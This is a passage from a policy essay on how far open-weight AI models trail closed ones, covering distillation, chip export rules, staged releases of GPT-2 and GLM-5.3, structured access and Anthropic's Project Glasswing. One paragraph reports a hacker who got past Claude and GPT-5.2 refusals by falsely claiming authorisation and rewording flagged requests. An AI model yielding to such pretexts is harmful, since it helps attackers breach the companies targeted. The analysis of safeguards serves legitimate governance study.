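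OpenAI revealed much less about how it built o1, but the general direction was publicly known. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for correct intermediate steps, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing on how to use more computation while answering. They describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, and the others work out how it was done and catch up. This fits the record better than a steady trend does. It also means the lag depends heavily on when someone measures it, because it should be longest just after an advance that competitors do not yet understand.

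### Distillation

Developers can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the strict technical sense, the new model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only its finished answers, so developers train on large numbers of those instead. They can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers, which many people also call distillation.

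Distillation almost certainly happens on a large scale. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain, and the figure measures attempts, not how much the resulting models improved.

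The most direct estimate of distillation's effect on the lag comes from DeepSeek. According to The News International, its researchers guessed in October 2026 that their lag behind the best American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. That would mean distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, the same range as the current lag. But this is an internal guess reported second-hand, and DeepSeek has never had to work without distillation long enough to test it.

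Lambert expected distillation to have a smaller effect. In Interconnects he argued that it helps Chinese companies but is "not a panacea", and that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that Chinese developers have gained points on the Intelligence Index faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation could be a cause, but the same article lists other explanations, including that following is easier than leading and that developers can tune their models to the kind of tasks in the index.

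OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder by detecting and blocking it, which may already be having an effect. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because the blocking had become more effective, according to an unnamed source quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026). Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Blocking therefore works best if every company with a strong closed model does it.

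Distillation also can't start until outsiders can use the stronger model. When a company keeps a model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos, competitors have to wait longer to copy it.

### Access to chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese companies legally got around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries, which let them train models without importing the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to avoid the existing limits, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

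*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing performance above 12 million, a measure that accounts for both chip speed and arithmetic precision. About 750 Nvidia H100s reach that level. Meta used some 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold covers almost any serious attempt to train a frontier model.

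The rule counts sites that work together as a single site, so data-centre operators cannot get under the threshold by dividing chips between buildings. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

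Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The same restrictions could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

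A longer interval between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and every release came two months behind the closed frontier, about as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. With a release every six months, the lag would rise from two months to eight before the next release, and average five. With a release every 12 months, it would rise to 14 and average eight. In practice, other developers would release some models in between, and Moonshot might use the extra time to train a better model.

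Nobody can yet tell how much the rule will matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before it took effect, existing customers still have some weeks of access, and the government may grant licences. The lag fell from well over a year in 2022 to about four months in 2026 despite earlier chip restrictions. It might have fallen further without them, and the rental route around them was open for most of that time.

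### Decisions to publish

These causes all affect when a developer can build a model, but the lag also depends on whether the developer publishes it. Until early 2025, the leading open-weight models were almost always Meta's. In February 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reported that all the widely discussed open-weight models of the previous 12 months had come from China. OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and the gpt-oss models of August 2025, though it had the best language models for much of that time. Amazon joined the leading publishers only in 2026, with Ergo.

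Different decisions about which models' weights to publish would have changed the lag, even with the same technology. If no company outside the United States had published weights, Amazon's Ergo would have been the best open-weight model, and Raschka's count for 3 December 2026 would have been 177 days instead of 93. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, there would have been no lag. The wait for an open equivalent of GPT-3 could have been much shorter than 23 months if DeepMind had released Gopher's weights.

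Developers can also make the lag longer for some skills than for others. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, because it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking. That choice makes the lag in hacking longer than the lag in coding, though Moonshot could reverse it in its next model.

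Closed developers also affect the measured lag when they delay releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier in July 2026 mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding stronger models, given legal uncertainty about releasing them. The article also estimates when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, released in April. The overall Chinese trend gives March 2027, 11 months after that release, while Moonshot's steeper trend gives late December 2026, about eight and a half months after it. Both lags are much longer than K3's, which was about five months on the same index.

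Policy can change the lag, though people arguing about policy often treat it as a fixed fact about technology. If an official designs a rule on the assumption that open-weight models trail by four months, the rule may change that figure. Chip restrictions can lengthen the lag by slowing Chinese developers, and liability for publishers could lengthen it by persuading them to keep their models closed. Public money for open models could shorten it. When a company publishes a model because open rivals are only slightly behind, it also changes the baseline for the next company making that decision.

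Financial pressure could change these decisions faster than any law. Models are expensive to develop, and Lambert argues in Interconnects that the supply of open ones depends entirely on whether businesses can afford to give them away. He expected the Chinese open-weight companies to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If a leading open-weight company then kept its next model's weights private and sold access instead, the measured lag would start to grow at once, even if the company's researchers had not fallen further behind the frontier.

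## Staged release

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model can release it in stages, waiting and looking for harm before each new one. At each stage, the developer can release a larger version of the model or open the same version to a wider audience. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size in 2019, and Zhipu staged GLM-5.3 by audience in August 2026.

### The case for holding back GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, reporting that the full version wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics. The company worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training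 data, the training code and the weights of the other three.

OpenAI's argument can be laid out like this:

1. People might misuse the full model, though nobody knows how much.
2. Waiting, and publishing smaller versions first, will produce evidence about misuse.
3. Nobody else will publish an equal model before that evidence arrives.
4. OpenAI can end a delay whenever it likes but can never undo publication.
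5. So OpenAI should publish in stages.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It claimed only that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time for discussion.

A rough inequality connects the premises. Let *H* be the harm that stopping the release would prevent, *q* the chance that a stage reveals a good reason to stop, *r* the chance that someone else publishes an equal model first, and *C* the cost of the delay to researchers and other users. Waiting is worthwhile when

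q × (1 − r) × H > C

Nobody could have estimated these numbers reliably in 2019. But the case for waiting fails if the model is harmless, if nobody learns anything from the stages, or if someone else is certain to release a copy first.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
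| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Partners had begun studying the risks, and no full-size copy was public |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | The last step added little credibility, and strong evidence of misuse was absent |

OpenAI's first posts gave the sizes of the three smaller versions of GPT-2 as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

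### What OpenAI learned in nine months

The best evidence was about how convincing GPT-2's text was. In August OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the results reflect human selection as well as GPT-2's writing ability.

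By November the Cornell researchers had compared different sizes of the model. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The final doubling in size raised the score less than a third as much as the previous one. OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish the full model, and it is a good reason, because the 774-million version was already public and accounted for most of the increase.

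Detection went less well. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on text from fine-tuned models. In November, OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text.

An example shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time for both human and machine posts. The detector will catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to 9%.

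Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that misuse was possible. OpenAI looked for real cases and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of actual misuse. This is only moderately reassuring, because until August the largest public version was less than a quarter the size of the full model, and OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own machines.

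The studies support the premise that waiting produces evidence, but much of that evidence came from partners with private access to models OpenAI had not yet published. OpenAI could have arranged that access without publishing any smaller version. The public stages mainly added a chance to watch for misuse and see what people built, such as a tool that completes programmers' code.

It is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. In August OpenAI released a model more than twice the size of the previous one, and wrote in the same post that the credibility research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new version could still change its plans, but did not specify how bad either would have to be. If no plausible finding would have stopped publication, *q* was close to zero and the stages only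 delayed publication while research was done.

### Copies, critics and a norm

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained Grover, a similar model of the same size, for only about $25,000. They held back its large versions, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

Others had to decide for themselves whether to follow. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he did not want to undermine an early attempt at caution. (His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

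On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a copy of the full-size model. Training it had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and they reported results similar to OpenAI's on most test datasets. They argued that plenty of other people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

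In May, OpenAI had already listed how likely others were to copy the model, and how soon, among its reasons for publishing the 355-million-parameter version. Yet after a full-size copy appeared, OpenAI waited almost eleven weeks before publishing its own full-size model on 5 November. By then other developers had released even larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

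That explanation makes sense only if the delay was meant to do more than keep GPT-2 from people who might misuse it. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment from the beginning and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that AI researchers would need norms about what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already did, and wanted GPT-2 to be a case study.

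Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution was exaggerated. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and making its work harder to reproduce. Others pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, set out a case for release because few people had yet made one thoughtfully, but left open whether OpenAI should have published.

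The critics were probably right about GPT-2, since the harm OpenAI feared did not visibly follow even after anyone could download a full-size model. But OpenAI did not have this evidence in February 2019, so its caution may still have been reasonable.

The norm of withholding large models worked better than one might expect. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. For six months, nobody published a full-size equivalent of GPT-2, although several groups had the means and no legal obligation to hold back. But the norm depended on everyone cooperating, and it ended when two people at one university published a full-size model.

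### Why staging by size stopped working

Releasing a model in stages by size works only if the largest version is the most dangerous and nobody else can publish its equal. Once the Brown University copy of GPT-2 was out, anyone with bad intentions could use that instead. Holding back OpenAI's largest version no longer delayed misuse, although OpenAI could still learn from its partners' research.

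Model size has also become a worse guide to danger. According to the model card Zhipu published with GLM-5.3's weights, the model uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 still more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on tests of exploiting software flaws. If Zhipu had released its models in order of size, it would have had no reason to treat these two differently.

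A developer can instead offer the full model to a limited audience first. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion, but Solaiman recorded that the weights leaked within 12 days of the hosted release. The leak only required copying a file, whereas the Brown researchers had needed skill and $50,000 to end OpenAI's staged release.

The leak also put the complete model into circulation all at once. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages by size, the public had only the smaller versions, and sharing those could not expose the full model. Stable Diffusion's hosted stage and final stage used the same weights, so the staging depended entirely on keeping those weights secret. Weights can leak only through someone who was given them or who broke in, so a developer staging by audience should keep the number of people with the file small.

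Stability already planned to publish, so the leak only shortened the delay. The leak would have been much more serious if the company had been using the delay to decide whether to publish at all.

### GLM-5.3, one audience at a time

Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Zhipu opened the API on 19 August, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost, and published the weights on 28 August, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

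Zhipu later offered this release as an example to others in a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), sorts models into three zones. Green models can go straight to open weights, and red models should not be released. For yellow models, which fall in between, the guide recommends restricted or staged release. According to the guide, GLM-5.3 went first to vetted partners, then to API users, and to everyone once the safety evaluations were complete.

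In practice the first two audiences overlapped. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could already use the model. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Unless the partners had access before the announcement, they were at most a day ahead of paying subscribers. The separation between using the model on Zhipu's servers and having the weights did clearly last two weeks.

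The release was also staged by size to a small extent. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that the weights of a smaller related model were out, one day before those of the full model. One day was too short to learn much about misuse of the smaller model.

The delay was still unusual. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for withholding weights. Concordia is not neutral about Zhipu, given their joint guide, but the researcher's claim is specific enough to check.

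The final licence lets people modify the model and use it commercially. ITHome reports one security condition: organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a review before selling access to GLM-5.3 as a service. That might restrain a large cloud company, but it would not stop a criminal with a private copy. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

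### What a few weeks can teach

Two weeks is enough to measure what a model can do. One of the hacking tests in Zhipu's model card has 869 tasks with a limit of two or six hours each, and testers with enough computers can run many at the same time. They can also spend a few days trying to train away a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues say it is necessary to test a model after this kind of hostile modification before publishing its weights, because the relevant measure is the most a skilled person could get out of it. Testers can do this only if the developer lets them modify the model.

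Watching ordinary customers is less useful. During the hosted stage, Zhipu had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy keeps only the training, which other people can undo. Two weeks without incident on Zhipu's servers is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when people run the weights themselves.

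Two weeks is also too short a time to notice uncommon events. Suppose that cases of misuse the developer could detect occur at random, once every two months on average. Two weeks would pass without a case about 79% of the time (e^(−14/61)), so the developer could conclude very little from seeing none. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 lasted nine months, and a period that long would pass without a case only about 1% of the time.

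Independent testers may also need longer than two weeks. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Anthropic, a competitor, published its own, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. Both assessments came too late to affect Zhipu's decision to release the weights.

Zhipu had announced the length of the delay in advance and published the weights exactly 14 days later. Perhaps its evaluation found nothing serious, or perhaps the company would have published almost regardless. The date alone is not enough to tell which. A developer could make a staged release more credible by announcing beforehand which results would lead it to postpone the weights.

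A longer stage would give better evidence but would also give competitors more time to end it by releasing an equally capable open-weight model. If such models appear at random, once every four months on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 11% during a two-week stage and 89% over nine months. OpenAI could use a long stage in 2019 partly because few groups were trying to publish such models, but the Brown copy still arrived before OpenAI had finished its release.

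Zhipu had close competitors from the start. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had the same overall score as GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so withholding GLM-5.3's weights kept little general ability from the public. The delay could make a difference in exploiting flaws, where Kimi K3 was much weaker, scoring 32% on one test to GLM-5.3's 54%. If Moonshot had published a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 on 18 August, Zhipu's partners could still have learned something in the remaining ten days, but withholding the weights would no longer have kept that skill from anyone able to run Moonshot's model.

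## Structured access

Zhipu gave up control of GLM-5.3 when it published the weights, as it had planned from the start. A developer can instead let people use a model without releasing its weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named this approach and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own copy.

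Under structured access, the developer does not plan to release the weights later, as it would in a staged release, and the controls can stay for as long as the model is in use. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as an example of structured access, because OpenAI could not control how people used the versions they downloaded, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news.

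### Lending the tool

Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can try to share the information without the dangerous part, but Shevlane thinks this rarely works for AI models. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This made the model unusable except to people who found a substitute online, and they could use it for anything. Publishing more or less of the information would not have limited people to the good uses.

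A hosted model avoids this problem because people can use it without receiving a copy. The developer can set rules for customers as well as limits on the model. For example, to prevent people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medicine from the training data or simply turn away customers who want it for that purpose. The developer can also give some customers more freedom than others and change the rules later.

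Shevlane's main example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to approved users through an API in June 2020. OpenAI generally allowed uses like extracting keywords, banned spam, and considered more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. A customer could build such a chatbot by putting a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss politics. OpenAI could check the customer's requests to see whether they followed this design.

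Shevlane also wanted hosted access to recover some of the benefits of open weights. A developer could let customers fine-tune a model on its servers after approving the change. Researchers could study the model's internals by sending analysis software to the developer, which would run it and return the results. The developer would still decide who got these privileges.

### What the argument assumes

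The case for structured access runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer can tell good use from bad well enough to block most of the bad without losing too much of the good.
2. The weights stay secret, and nobody can rebuild the model from its answers.
3. Nobody else soon publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things.
4. So controlled access prevents harm that publishing the weights would allow, and keeps most of the benefit.

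Shevlane discusses at length how to tell uses apart and how to protect the weights. His argument also requires that no equivalent open model exist, though he only implies this. A rule against sending spam with GPT-3 does not restrain someone who can run an equally good model on their own computer.

Telling good use from bad is difficult in computer security, where professionals attack systems to test them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, describes a young man who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. According to Uren, a hired tester and a criminal can make identical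 requests, so a developer also has to know something about the person.

Keeping the weights secret does not stop competitors from distilling the model. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of requests per customer, which slows distillation but also restricts legitimate heavy users.

### From GPT-3 to LLaMA

In the 23 months before Meta's OPT-175B matched GPT-3, OpenAI's rules could limit misuse, as Shevlane hoped, because a spammer whom OpenAI turned away could not download an equally good model.

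Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023. It reviewed researchers' applications case by case and sent the weights to those it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Once Meta had sent out the weights, it could not monitor the recipients or revoke their access.

The leak also largely ended GPT-3's lead. Meta had reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests, and a good home computer could run a compressed copy of it. OpenAI's controls on GPT-3 therefore lost most of their value about 33 months after the company described the model, although its own security had not failed. Less than two weeks after the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had no open equivalent.

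In September 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed alternatives to full open release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought it was still reasonable to publish the weights of most models, but that some future models might be too dangerous. They asked what people wanted from openness and looked for other ways to provide it. For example, a company could give outside researchers special access to examine a model, and give the public a say in how it developed its models, without publishing the weights.

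Structured access takes time to set up and depends on the developer's continued cooperation. It makes most sense when a model will have no open equivalent for a year or more. If an equivalent is due in four months, a researcher may do better to wait for its weights than to negotiate for access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them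 up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

Shevlane had described controls that might last as long as the model. Anthropic expected its restriction to matter only temporarily, because it predicted from the first day that others would soon have the same capability. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have it in 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release their models without safeguards. Glasswing therefore needed the premise about open equivalents to hold only until defenders had fixed the flaws.

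Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, while noting that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky security and biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had not found a precise way to tell good requests from bad, so it accepted that some legitimate security work would be passed on too. The public got most of the model's general ability, but only selected organisations could use its full hacking skills.

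### What Glasswing achieved

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, the reported total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified flaws, with another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Of these, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic considers this an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

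Outsiders cannot check the partners' numbers. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source flaws it finds itself, and these show where the work gets stuck:

| Open-source flaws, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
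| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they checked to be real, though this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all the flaws found. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

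The security company VulnCheck reports far fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 more than in September. Garrity used Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, which evidently lags behind the company's summary figures. In September, his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 421 patches in the summary but only 202 on the list. By the summary figures, maintainers patched about 208 more flaws in two months, but Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 new ones in the same period.

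Garrity is more persuasive about severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos and found that only one was real and that its severity was low. Headline counts that rely on the model's own ratings probably exaggerate the danger greatly.

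VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity thinks this undermines the warnings about Mythos. But one would expect a low number either if Glasswing had achieved its purpose of letting defenders reach the flaws first, or if the flaws were never much use to attackers.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, because publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look, but waiting also delays the best evidence for the programme. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

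Flaws are probably hardest to get fixed in open-source software, where repairs may depend on volunteers. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they could assign staff to the repairs. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers with fixes. Developers can use the credits to have Claude write patches, but somebody still has to review them.

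### Checking identities instead of choosing partners

One week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded a programme that took a different approach, planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could prove their identity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison (2026) noted that individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government identity document, but had to submit a further application to use the best security tools.

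Anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but how much security work it would do for them depended on verification. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that was already public. The model refused to write a working exploit for an ordinary user. It would write one for a verified defender to test their own system, but would not run it against a live website. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would do that for a small group subject to stricter checks. OpenAI expected this version to be more permissive than the ordinary one but did not expect it to be much more capable.

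Identity checks partly solve the problem in Uren's example. The hacker could claim to be an authorised tester because nobody asked for proof. If OpenAI had known his name, it could have banned him and told the police, and he might not have tried. But an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends, and criminals can use stolen identities or a verified colleague's account.

In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's method. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and Glasswing's members moved to the highest. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request when the user was unverified. At the lowest verified level, Defense Access, they blocked 46. At the next level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as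 many as it did without safeguards. These results suggest that the controls can reliably separate customers once Anthropic has decided whom to trust, but the test did not cover whether Anthropic trusts the right people.

### Who gets to decide

Structured access puts the developer in charge of a capability that other people need. Shevlane himself raised the objection that companies with a commercial interest might make bad decisions without being accountable to anyone. By June 2026 Axios was describing Anthropic and OpenAI as "kingmakers" in computer security, because a security firm's success could now depend on which models it was allowed to use. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that open models spread capabilities that a few rich organisations would otherwise control. Hugging Face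 distributes open models, so it has an interest in this argument, as Anthropic has in the opposite one.

Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and leave the company to apply them, much as shops apply age limits on alcohol. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it similarly suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. So far Anthropic has chosen the members itself, though it has consulted the American government.

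Shevlane also doubts that publishing a technology spreads power. A person who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others use it. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones making arrests. The handcuffs comparison works well for surveillance software, which employees can hardly use against their employers. It works less well for tools that find security flaws, since a small company needs no special authority to fix its own code.

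The objection from concentration is strongest when the lag is long, because customers then have no alternative. If an open equivalent is only a few months away, a company that Anthropic refuses can wait for it. But a short lag does not remove the problem, because each new closed model gives its developer another period of control. Closed models have recently been released every 51 days on average, so with a four-month lag, two or three of them have no open equivalent at any given time. A security firm that needs the latest capability would still depend on the same few suppliers.

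### Defenders left out

Glasswing's 11 named launch partners were all headquartered in the United States. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations and extended membership to many more countries, bringing the total to about 200 members. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also described the American and allied lead in AI as a security priority, so the exclusion of some countries was partly deliberate.

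People outside the programme benefit when its members repair shared software. A hospital in Peru that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes without access to Mythos, provided it installs the update. The fixes don't help with the hospital's custom software or a badly configured network. Public models can also find many flaws, and Anthropic now lets independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards apply for Defense Access. Individuals cannot apply for the higher levels, so a freelance tester may still be unable to do work that a company's team can do.

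This objection holds whatever the lag, although the harm differs. If an open-weight model reaches Mythos's level some months after Glasswing's members get access, the members have had those months to prepare. An excluded organisation that waits for the open model has had no time, because attackers can download it on the same day. If the lag is long, other people's patches will at least have reached the organisation by then. Widening access early therefore matters most when the lag is short, because the excluded organisation has neither the patches nor any experience with the tool.

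### The claim that restriction is moot

Uren argued in June 2026 that open-weight models had made the dispute over Mythos pointless. He said that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He called trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should therefore concentrate on making systems more secure.

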